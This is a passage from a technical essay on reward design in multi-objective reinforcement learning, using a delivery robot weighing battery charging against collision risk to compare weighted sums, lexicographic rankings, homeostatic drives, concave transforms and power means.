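The change of route is a fault only if the designer wanted avoiding collisions to take strict priority over charging. Over 10,000 low-battery runs, the robot now gains about 8,000 charges for one collision. If the designer chose a weight of 1,000 because a collision is as bad as losing 1,000 charges, taking the detour is correct, and it was also correct to stop when the detour was more dangerous.

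Even a single environment may have no threshold if the agent can choose from a continuous range. Suppose the robot picks a speed $v$ between 0 and 1, reaches the charger with probability $v$ and hits someone with probability $v^2$. Under a strict ranking, the robot chooses a speed of 0. The weighted sum, $v - \rho v^2$, is highest at $v = 1/(2\rho)$, which is above 0 for every finite ratio $\rho$. The earlier argument fails here because there is no smallest gap $\delta$. The practical difference may be slight, though. At a ratio of 1,000, the robot moves at a speed of 0.0005, and its chance of hitting someone is one in four million.

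### What very large weights do to learning

A larger weight multiplies the errors in the agent's estimates as well as the reward. Suppose the robot is blocking a fire exit, so it can't stop, and must choose between two detours. Each has a 0.1% chance of a collision, but one reaches the charger 80% of the time and the other 75%. After 10,000 trials of a detour, random variation in the number of collisions leaves an error of about 0.0003 in the estimated risk. A weight of 1,000 turns this into an error of about 0.32 in the detour's score, more than six times the 0.05 difference between the detours. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about ten million trials per detour. An agent that estimated the chance of charging separately would have an error of only 0.004 in that estimate after 10,000 trials, so it could easily tell which detour was better for the battery.

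Rounding can have the same effect. The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks hold about seven significant digits. If the safety term reaches 20 million, adding 1 for a successful charge may not change the stored total.

Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. In experiments by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into lava, and a quarter of its moves were random. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones slowed training.

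*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that can either answer a question or abstain. To make it answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right, the reward has to be 1 for a correct answer, −99 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Penalties this large can dominate the updates to the shared parameters and make training unstable. One remedy is to multiply all three rewards by 0.01, which limits the penalty to 0.99 without changing the best decision. The same rescaling would keep the delivery robot's rewards in a manageable range, but it would also shrink the charging reward, so collisions would still account for nearly all of the variation in the total.

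The best penalty size also varies by task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) tests different penalty sizes in a setup where a safeguard replaces unsafe actions and the agent learns a penalty for proposing them. Every size tested worked on a pendulum task, but only the larger ones gave stable learning for a simulated quadrotor. A small penalty worked best in a navigation task where performance and safety conflicted, even though a designer would want to raise the weight in that situation.

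Some popular algorithms reward the agent for varying its choices, which helps it explore. They choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much the choices vary. At a ratio of 1,000, Stop scores 0 and Detour scores −0.20, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the robot still takes the detour about 12% of the time. At a ratio of 2,000 the detour becomes very rare, but its probability never reaches zero. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove that no finite penalty exactly reproduces a strict safety constraint under this kind of training. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, however, the agent's most likely action matches the constrained solution. A designer who uses such an algorithm should therefore have the robot always take its most likely action after training.

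### The axioms behind a single number

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences a single number can represent. They considered preferences between *lotteries*, in which each possible outcome has a probability. Their theorem rests on four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
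- **Transitivity:** a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers, called utilities, are unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

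Continuity is the axiom that requires an exchange rate. Let A be a successful charge, B an empty battery with nobody hurt, and C a collision. At a ratio of $\rho$ these score 1, 0 and $-\rho$, so the robot is indifferent between B and a gamble on A and C when the chance of A is

$$p = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The break-even point is 98.04% at a ratio of 50 and 99.88% at a ratio of 800. A larger weight moves it closer to 100%, but it always stays below 100%. Someone who would refuse every gamble that includes a collision has no break-even point, because they prefer B at any $p$ below 100% and A at 100%.

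In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved a theorem about preferences that need not satisfy Continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states it this way: preferences satisfy the other three axioms if and only if a vector of utilities can represent them, with expected values compared in lexicographic order. A vector with one entry gives the ordinary theory, while two or more entries give a non-compensatory rule that passes the scaling check.

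The economist Gérard Debreu showed, also in 1954, that no real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order on the plane. Suppose the points $(x, y)$ in the unit square are ranked by $x$ and then by $y$, and a function $u$ gives better points higher numbers. For each $x$, the numbers between $u(x,0)$ and $u(x,1)$ form an interval. These intervals cannot overlap, because every point with a larger $x$ ranks higher. Each interval contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as values of $x$. But one can number the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is impossible for the points on a line, so no such $u$ exists.

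This doesn't contradict the finite-weight argument, because any ranking of finitely many options can be represented with numbers. The difference appears when a reward must rank every policy, including randomised ones, not just pick the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of all policies only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum. This excludes lexicographic order, except in trivial cases.

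The delivery robot shows that a weighted sum can pick the same best policy as the strict ranking and still order other policies differently. Policy X always takes the detour. Policy Y takes the corridor 4.9% of the time and otherwise stops, so it has a 4.85% chance of charging and a 0.098% chance of a collision. The strict ranking puts Y above X because Y is slightly safer. At a ratio of 1,000, X scores −0.20 and Y scores −0.93, so the weighted sum puts X above Y, although both methods rank always stopping first. Raising the ratio above about 37,600 puts Y above X. But if Y takes the corridor 4.99% of the time, the necessary ratio is about 375,000, and it keeps rising as the percentage approaches five.

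Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. That is a good reason in general, but this pair is a poor argument for strict ranking, because few people would give up more than nine-tenths of the robot's successful charges to prevent two collisions in 100,000 runs.

### The Safety First axiom

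Hausner's theorem does not specify how many utilities the vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues find a condition under which two are enough. They introduce one outcome, $o^\dagger$, that is worse than any other by more than any gain could offset. Their *Safety First* axiom requires that for any two safe lotteries $p$ and $q$, and any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

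The symbol $\prec$ means "is worse than". Even if $p$ is much better than $q$, adding any chance of the unsafe outcome to $p$, however small, makes it worse than $q$. This violates Continuity for the same reason that refusing to gamble on a collision does. Shakerinava and colleagues keep Continuity for comparisons between safe outcomes, so the agent can still, for example, trade charging time against energy use.

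They prove that these preferences correspond to a utility with two parts. A safe outcome scores $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is its ordinary utility, and an unsafe outcome scores $(-1, 0)$. The expected first part is the probability of staying safe, minus 1. The expected second part is the expected reward, with unsafe outcomes counted as zero. Detour scores about (−0.001, 0.80) and Stop scores (0, 0). Stop has the higher first part, so the robot stops. It would still stop if the detour's risk fell to 0.01%, with no need to adjust a weight.

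In a sequence of steps, the two parts follow a rule much like the Bellman equation. If an event $e$ is followed by a sequence $\tau$, then

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1 + u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

The expected value of the factor $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so a reward of 1 followed by a 10% chance of disaster counts as 0.9. A car that drives 500 metres and then crashes gets no credit for the distance, but it got nearly full credit under the CARLA reward that Knox and colleagues examined.

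Shakerinava and colleagues prove that finite MDPs with lexicographically ranked rewards always have a deterministic optimal policy, as ordinary finite MDPs do. One such policy is best from every starting state, and the agent can find it by choosing the action with the lexicographically highest Q-value. Constrained MDPs lack this guarantee because they also violate Independence.

The theorem assumes that every reward is discounted, but the safety part of the two-part utility is not. A direct argument gives the same result when the second part is discounted. If the agent is limited in each state to the actions that preserve the highest chance of staying safe, every policy it can follow achieves that chance. Finding the policy with the best expected reward is then an ordinary MDP problem. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov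 Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, use a two-stage method for a similar pair of aims, maximizing first the probability of staying safe and then the average reward.

Safety First is demanding for a robot that works near people, because almost every action there carries some risk. The second part of the utility matters only when two options are exactly equally safe. If one route has a collision risk of 0.0010% and another 0.0011%, the robot must take the first even if it is ten times longer. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

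### The dispute over whether one reward is enough

In "Reward is Enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that one can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. Their reward is a single number, which they argued can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regarded multi-objective learning as a method for special cases that a solution to the general problem would also cover.

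Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They accept that a single reward may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn by imitation, but they object to it as a general account of goals. One of their objections is that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose the robot has a fourth route with an 85% chance of charging and a 1% chance of a collision. No other single option is better on both needs. The route beats Detour only at ratios below about 5.6 and beats Corridor only at ratios above 14, so no ratio selects it. Missing this route matters less if the robot can randomise. Taking Corridor on 47% of runs and Detour on the rest gives an 89% chance of charging and a slightly lower risk of collision than the fourth route.

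Vamplew and colleagues also argue that the body cannot combine pain and hunger into one signal, citing as evidence that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But a difference in urgency does not rule out a common scale, since fixed weights can produce different behaviour as an animal becomes hungrier. Their point about lexicographic order is stronger because Debreu's result supports it.

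*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) establishes exactly when a single reward can express a goal. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of what the agent observes and does. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, called temporal $\gamma$-indifference. The fifth axiom requires that placing the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed discount factor. Sutton's hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the goals that satisfy all five axioms. A strict priority for safety violates the Continuity axiom, so no such reward can represent it, although a large weight may produce the same behaviour in a particular building.

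Later papers accept this theorem and argue about which goals the axioms leave out. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question Completeness, since a person may find happiness and justice impossible to compare. They recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that evolution involves a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the hypothesis was not designed to capture. Neither objection shows that a robot's designer should reject Continuity.

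A designer can test that axiom by asking whether any chance of a collision, however small, would be acceptable in return for a charge. Someone who would accept one in 10,000 but nothing higher has a ratio of about 10,000, and a weighted sum with that ratio expresses their preference. Someone who would refuse however small the chance has no such ratio. Before ruling out a weighted sum, though, they should check whether they would still refuse if stopping also carried a small risk, for example because people can trip over a robot stopped in a corridor.

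## Reshaping rewards so that severe shortfalls count for more

A weighted sum trades one need against another at the same rate whether a need is nearly met or badly unmet. A designer may instead want the tenth point of damage to lower the reward more than the first, or a unit of charge to count for more when the battery is nearly empty than when it is nearly full. The designer can do this by applying a nonlinear function to each need's reward before adding, or by replacing the sum with a product or a minimum. These designs limit how far one need can make up for another without ranking the needs.

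### Concave transforms

A function is concave if each extra unit adds no more than the one before it. The designer applies such a function to each need's score and adds the results:

$$U = \sum_i f_i(c_i x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the score for need $i$, with zero as the neutral point, and $c_i$ is a scaling factor. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, compared several choices of $f$. The one that did best joins an exponential curve for losses to a logarithm for gains:

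$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A need at −3 contributes −19.1 to the total, while a need at +3 contributes only 1.4. To cancel the −19.1, a second need would have to reach about 194 million. The rule is still compensatory, but a severe shortfall dominates the total, so the agent mostly works on whichever need is worst off. The rule is therefore called "soft maximin", after the maximin rule of raising the lowest score as far as possible.

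If the exponential curve continues on the positive side, $f$ never exceeds 1. With two needs, no gain on one can then make up for a shortfall of more than $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) on the other. With $n$ needs, the cut-off is $\ln n$. The rule is therefore non-compensatory for severe shortfalls but still permits trade-offs between mild ones. However, it gives the agent almost no reason to pursue large gains.

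A third design leaves performance linear and squares the violations of a safety need. The tenth violation then adds 19 to the penalty and the first adds only 1, as intended. But squaring also makes the penalty for small amounts nearly zero. If the delivery robot's designer squares the expected number of collisions, Corridor's 0.02 becomes 0.0004. The scaling factor on safety then has to exceed about 22 before the robot prefers the detour, whereas a weight of 10 was enough without squaring.

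### Homeostatic drives

Animals keep variables such as body temperature and blood sugar close to a preferred level, a process that biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward. They describe the animal's internal state by a list of variables $h_1, \dots, h_N$, give each a set point $h_i^*$, and define the *drive* as a distance from the set points:

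$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}}$$

The reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

For a robot with one such need, the drive could be the square of the missing charge, $(100 - h)^2$, where $h$ is the charge in percent. Falling from 80% to 70% then raises the drive from 400 to 900, a penalty of 500. Falling from 20% to 10% raises it from 6,400 to 8,100, a penalty of 1,700, which is more than three times as large for the same loss of charge.

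This protects the battery but puts anyone in the robot's way at greater risk. Suppose a collision carries a fixed penalty of 50,000. For a guaranteed gain of ten percentage points of charge, a robot at 70% will accept a collision risk of up to 1%, and a robot at 10% will accept up to 3.4%. The corridor carries a 2% risk, so the robot stays out of it at 70% and drives through at 10%, even though a pedestrian's injury would be equally bad in both cases.

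The scale of the deficit matters too. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) defines its deficit as half the squared distance from the set point. The factor of one half makes no difference if the drive is the only reward, but with a fixed collision penalty of 50,000, it halves the acceptable risks to 0.5% and 1.7%, so the depleted robot also avoids the corridor.

Keramati and Gutkin recommend exponents with $n > m > 1$, because the drive then reproduces several facts about animals, such as that hungry rats work harder for food and that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. The suppression arises because a large deficit in one need shrinks the reward for attending to another. This matters if a designer includes people's safety among the needs, because a large deficit elsewhere also shrinks the penalty for harming someone. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, suppose hitting someone moves the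 safety variable two units from its set point. If the battery is full, the drive rises from 0 to 4. If the battery is four units short, the drive rises from 16 to about 16.5, roughly an eighth as much. With $m = 1$, the drive is a plain sum, so the battery level doesn't change the penalty.

A reward based on changes also needs a discount factor below 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that the policy with the highest discounted reward is then also the one with the smallest discounted deviation from the set points. In discrete steps, one can see this by rearranging the sum of rewards:

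$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})\right] = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D(H_t)$$

Without discounting, only the first and last states affect the total reward. A robot that lets its charge drop from 80% to 10% and then recharges to 80% loses 7,700 in reward and gets 7,700 back, so it scores the same as a robot that never let the charge drop. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it scores 770 lower.

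Rewarding the return to normal is dangerous when the variable tracks harm to people, because it cancels most of the penalty for causing that harm. Suppose the designer's safety variable adds 2,000 to the drive during a collision and returns to normal on the next step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot loses 2,000 and then gains a discounted 1,980, so the net penalty for hitting someone is 20. The designer should either make the deviation permanent or penalize the collision separately from the drive.

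Keramati and Gutkin also found that a simulated agent can learn to stay near its set point without first visiting dangerous extremes. The agent began 30 units away, had no prior information about which actions were good, and could move one unit at a time. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units from the set point, because each step away brought a penalty that discouraged another. The result depends on danger building up gradually, as it does when a battery runs down but not in a collision.

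Some later work replaces the set point with a preferred range, as *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) does for variables such as energy and heat. If a robot's preferred battery range is 40% to 90% and the penalty is zero throughout, a robot at 60% gains nothing immediate by charging and has less reason to take risks for it. It becomes willing to take risks again once its charge drops below 40%. Urgency makes sense at that point because an agent in poor condition may also be less able to restore itself, which *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes as vulnerability. A robot that slows down on a low battery should therefore recharge early, before the drive becomes steep.

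A set point also removes the incentive to collect more of something without limit, which is an advantage over a reward that keeps growing. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that homeostatic goals help with both alignment and safety, an idea its author has developed since 2017. But a set point does not restrain an agent that is still far below it.

### The minimum and the product

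The minimum scores an option by its worst need, so no gain on any other need can raise the score:

$$U_{\min} = \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The product scores an option by multiplying the needs together, so a zero on any need makes the total zero:

$$U_{\text{prod}} = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n$$

For the product to make sense, the scores cannot be negative. The designer can measure the robot's safety by its chance of not colliding:

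| Option | Charging | Not colliding | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.970 |
| Detour | 0.80 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.799 |
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules select the corridor, the most dangerous option for people. The minimum blocks compensation completely, but this protects whichever need scores lowest and does not by itself protect people. Not colliding scores at least 0.98 in every option, so the battery has the lowest score in Detour and Stop, and no amount of safety can make up for it.

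Those numbers depend on the scales. A 2% chance of hitting someone barely lowers the safety score if only a certain collision scores zero. Suppose the designer instead scores any collision risk of $L$ or more as zero, and a smaller risk $q$ as $1 - q/L$. Under both the minimum and the product, the robot switches to the detour once $L$ falls below 10%. With $L$ at 2%, Corridor scores 0 on safety and Detour scores 0.95, so Detour wins easily.

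With $L$ at 0.1%, all three options tie at zero overall, because Corridor and Detour fail on safety and Stop fails on charging. The designer can break the tie by deciding that a stranded robot is not a total failure, since someone can fetch it. If an empty battery scores 0.5 instead of 0, Stop has the highest score. Choosing where each score reaches zero therefore requires roughly the same judgement about batteries and injuries as choosing a weight.

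The scaling check also gives odd results here. The product passes because multiplying every charging score by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged. Yet the product is still compensatory, because a fall in the chance of not colliding from 1 to 0.5 is exactly offset by a rise in the chance of charging from 0.4 to 0.8. Under the minimum, multiplying the charging scores by ten moves the robot from the corridor to the detour, because the battery is no longer the lowest score. A designer who enlarges a need's reward under this rule to give it more influence therefore gives it less.

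Between the average and the minimum lies a family of rules called power means:

$$\mu_p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as the product, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, build a robotics method on this family. Each need has a score between 0 and 1, and they prove that if the mean of $n$ scores is $y$, no single score can be lower than

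$$\sqrt[p]{n(y^{p} - 1) + 1}$$

Their worked example gives a guarantee of 0.38 for two needs with $p = -2$ and $y = 0.9$, but the formula gives 0.83 for those inputs. The 0.38 figure is the result for $y = 0.5$. At $y = 0.5$, the geometric mean guarantees 0.25, and the average guarantees nothing because one score could be 1 and the other 0.

A change in one score can be balanced by a change in another only if it is small enough, although El Mabsout and colleagues also state that any change can be balanced this way. At $p = -2$, if two needs both score 0.5 and one falls to 0.2, no value of the other restores the mean. So with a negative $p$, as with the bounded exponential, a gain in one need can make up for a mild loss in another but not a severe one.

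A positive offset $\delta$ gives one need priority over another by raising the lower-priority score from $x$ to $(x + \delta)/(1 + \delta)$. The agent then works first on the need without the offset. Applying the largest permitted offset, 1, to the robot's charging score changes the three values to 0.995, 0.90 and 0.50. The minimum and the product still select the corridor, because the safety scores remain close together, between 0.98 and 1.

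### Why past rewards start to matter

The ordinary Bellman equation lets an agent choose its next action without considering the rewards it has already received. This is safe with a weighted sum, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, show how it fails when the agent maximizes the product of its total rewards. If an agent can collect future rewards of (1, 1) or (10, 0), the products of the future rewards alone are 1 and 0, so (1, 1) looks better. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) or (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is much better.

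Their taxi example shows how this changes the policy an agent needs. A taxi has three time intervals left and earns a separate reward for rides in each of two neighbourhoods. It can finish with totals of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). The outcome (1, 1) never has the highest weighted sum, but it does have the highest product of the two totals. To reach (1, 1), the taxi has to serve a ride in the first neighbourhood and then leave. It is in the same place before and after that ride but must act differently, so a rule based on position alone won't work.

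A designer must also decide whether to apply the curve before or after averaging over runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs end with totals of (10, 0) for its two needs, and half with (0, 10). Averaging the totals first gives (5, 5), which has a geometric mean of 5. Taking the geometric mean of each run first gives 0 every time, so the average is also 0. For any concave rule, the result of transforming each run first is never higher than the result of averaging first.

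Peng and colleagues maximise the average of the transformed totals. They accept that transforming the averages can make sense for a decision that repeats many times, but doing so does not optimise the outcome of any particular run. The particular run matters most to someone in the corridor, because safe journeys on other days do not undo an injury.

This distinction changes what the robot's scores mean. In a single run, the robot either charges or doesn't, and either hits someone or doesn't, so the minimum and the product are both 1 if it charges without a collision and 0 otherwise. Averaged over runs, Corridor again ranks first, with a score between 0.97 and 0.98, depending on whether the collisions happen on the runs that also fail to charge. Detour scores about 0.80 and Stop scores 0. Worse, a run that ends with a flat battery gets the same zero as a run that ends with an injured person.

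A concave transform has a similar weakness for events that happen at most once per run. If the total for such an event is always 0 or −1, the transform can only change the value assigned to −1, which is the same as changing a weight. Under the exponential-logarithmic function, a collision scores −1.72 and a charge scores 0.69. Averaged over runs, this is a weighted sum in which a collision counts about 2.5 times as much as a charge, and the robot takes the corridor. The transform does more than change a weight only when harm varies in severity or can happen several times in a run.

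To find the best policy for averaged transformed totals, Peng and colleagues extend the Bellman equation. The value now depends on the state $s$, the vector of rewards collected so far $\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}}$, and the number of steps left $t$ out of a total of $T$:

$$V^*(s, \mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}}, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\; V^*\!\left(s',\; \mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}} + \gamma^{T-t}\mathbf{R}(s,a),\; t-1\right)$$

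When no steps remain, the value is $W(\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}})$, where $W$ is the chosen nonlinear function and $\mathbf{R}_{\text{acc}}$ is the running total of discounted rewards. The calculation works backwards from there. At each earlier step, the agent tries every action, adds its discounted reward to the total, and looks up the value of arriving in the next state with that new total. Because $W$ is applied only once, to the final total, it does not need to be split into one-step pieces.

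The running totals can take many values, so the algorithm rounds them down to multiples of a grid size $\alpha$. Its running time grows with $(T/\alpha)^d$ for $T$ steps and $d$ needs. With 100 steps and a grid size of 1, there are about 10,000 combinations of totals for two needs and ten billion for five. The accuracy guarantee also requires $W$ to be smooth, so that a small change in the totals cannot make its value jump.

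Peng and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 15-by-15 grid where a taxi serves two to five queues of passengers in 100 steps, with ten random starts per method. With two queues, its geometric mean was 7.6, against 6.4 for the best alternative and 0 for an equally weighted sum. With five queues, the figures were 2.3, 1.2 and 0. It did less well on the minimum, scoring 3.0 with two queues against 4.1 for a simpler method that serves the queues in turn. The tests used a coarser grid size than the guarantee requires, which may explain the lower minimum.

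In another test, an agent gathers resources on a grid while avoiding enemies, and its score is

$$R - \max\left(0,\; (D-2)^3\right)$$

where $R$ is the number of resources and $D$ the damage taken. The algorithm averaged 3.4, more than twice the score of the best alternative. The formula charges nothing for the first two units of damage, 1 for three units and 27 for five. If damage meant injuries to people, this curve would leave the first two injuries free.

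### Experiments with learning agents

The early experiments on soft maximin used small grid worlds. In the main one, an agent carries bottles along a row of tiles. When it holds two, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile. It receives one reward for delivering bottles quickly and another that penalises bottles on the ground. A separate performance score, which the agent never receives, subtracts 50 for each bottle left behind. Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 100 times. The exponential-logarithmic agent learned faster than one that puts safety first up to a threshold, and so made fewer serious mistakes while learning, although both eventually performed equally well. The exponential-logarithmic agent did poorly in another task, where it had to push a box without trapping it in a corner.

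Follow-up work by the same group tested how agents respond as one reward grows. An agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. The researchers raised the value of the gold tile in steps from 0.1 to 1.6. At the highest value, the exponential-logarithmic agent spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps on gold, while an agent with the bounded exponential spent 40. The first agent collected 413 more units of gold and let its food and drink fall slightly. The researchers wanted an agent that would accept a small loss elsewhere for a large gain, but the same response would be a fault if the loss were to people's safety.

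Another line of work gives each need its own learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, placed an agent on a grid with four resources and four internal levels that slowly ran down. They compared one neural network, trained on the combined drive, with four smaller networks that each learned Q-values for a single drive. Both designs had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million, and trained for 30,000 steps. The agent with separate networks reached its set points sooner and needed almost no random exploration. This is probably because actions preferred by one network took the agent to places that the other networks would not have led it to.

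Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the agent's four levels at 20, far above its set point of 5. The agent with separate networks kept the other three levels steady, but the agent with a single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover. The reward formulas may explain much of this difference. The combined drive used exponents of 4 and 2, so a large deviation in one need shrinks the reward for correcting the others. If the program followed the published formula, the fixed level cut the reward for removing a one-unit deficit in another level from 1 to about 0.002. Each separate network's reward depended only on its own drive, so the fixed level did not reduce the rewards for correcting the other three.

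Using separate learners does not prevent trades, though, because the rule that combines them still determines what the agent will give up. Dulberg and colleagues added the four networks' Q-values and took the action with the highest total, so their rule was a weighted sum with equal weights. The sum is also flawed because each network's values assume a different future policy.

A 2025 method by El Mabsout and colleagues applies the nonlinear rule at this point. It learns a Q-value for each need, multiplies it by $1-\gamma$ so that it lies between 0 and 1, and trains the agent to maximise a power mean of the results. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, it reached a reward of 2,000 after 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600 for the fastest competing method and 154,400 for the algorithm it extends. These figures use the benchmark's original reward, which the new method did not train on directly.

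The method also blocks a trade-off in the hopping-robot task. The original reward adds forward speed and a constant for staying upright, so an agent can earn about 1,000 by standing still. El Mabsout and colleagues scored the speed of each limb separately and required all of them to move forward, so standing still scored almost zero. After 48,000 steps, the average reward over ten runs was 2,289 with their rule and 750 without it. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in the limb scores. El Mabsout and colleagues also report that the method's final performance is lower than that of competing methods, and that errors in the estimated Q-values can lead it to favour the wrong need.

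None of these tasks put a person at risk. The robotics method and the soft maximin agents in the bottle and box tasks also transform expected future values without the running totals that Peng and colleagues' equation requires. The agents that collected food, drink and gold did keep track of their past rewards. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024, last revised in November 2025) is a benchmark that covers more of the relevant behaviours. Its eight main environments test whether agents keep needs near a set point, balance several objectives, stop when they have enough and share resources with others. A designer can use such tests to catch an agent that hoards or neglects a need, but the delivery robot would need a further test in which its battery is nearly empty and the shortest way to the charger is full of people.

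## Ranking the needs

Under a strict ranking, or lexicographic order, a lower need affects the choice only between options that tie on every higher need. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced this idea to reinforcement learning in 1998. Values that an agent learns from experience almost never tie exactly, so later methods usually count two options as tied if they differ by no more than a fixed amount, the *slack*. Slack makes the method workable, but it also permits some trade-offs, since the agent can give up a small amount of a higher need to gain on a lower one.

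### Removing actions need by need

The algorithm that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 keeps a separate set of Q-values for each need. To choose an action in state $s$, the agent starts with the set of all available actions, $A_0(s)$, and works down the ranking. For each need $i$, it finds the highest Q-value among the remaining actions and removes every action that falls short of it by more than the slack $\tau$:

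$$A_i(s) = \left\{\, a \in A_{i-1}(s) \;:\; Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,a') - \tau \,\right\}$$

After the last need, the agent picks at random from the remaining actions. During training it also sometimes takes a completely random action, with a probability that gradually falls to zero.

The agent learns the Q-values for each need with a modified form of Q-learning:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[\, r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',a') \,\right]$$

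The maximum covers only the actions that the higher needs permit in the next state. Suppose the robot can either plug into a nearby socket that works half the time or drive to the lobby, where it will have to choose between Corridor, Detour and Stop. Neither first move endangers anyone. Ignoring discounting, ordinary Q-learning assigns the lobby a battery value of 0.99, because Corridor has a 99% chance of reaching the charger. But with people's safety ranked first, the robot will choose Stop in the lobby, and its battery will run out. The restricted update assigns the lobby a value of 0, so the robot uses the socket.

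Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. Every discount factor must be below 1, unless every policy eventually ends the episode. The learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough for the agent to keep learning, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The slack must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' Q-values, for any need in any state.

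Because the robot has to try everything, it must drive down the busy corridor again and again while it learns. Skalse and colleagues promise a safe policy only at the end of training, so this kind of learning belongs in a simulator.

The condition on slack is hard to meet because the designer usually doesn't know the smallest difference in advance. For the delivery robot, it is 0.1 percentage points, the difference in collision risk between Detour and Stop. Read literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, since a tie is a difference of zero. But a strict ranking uses a lower need only to break ties, so the condition makes sense only if tied pairs are exempt.

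The slack must be large enough to absorb estimation errors. If the robot that can't stop has tried two detours 10,000 times each, and both have a true risk of 0.1%, their estimated risks will typically differ by 0.04 or 0.05 percentage points through chance alone. With no slack, the robot would take whichever detour had the lower estimate and ignore the battery. With a slack of 0.09 points, it would nearly always treat the two as tied. But if it could also stop, it would wrongly treat a given detour as equal to stopping nearly half the time, because the detour's estimated risk would be within 0.09 points of zero. It would need many more trials before a single slack could separate real differences from noise.

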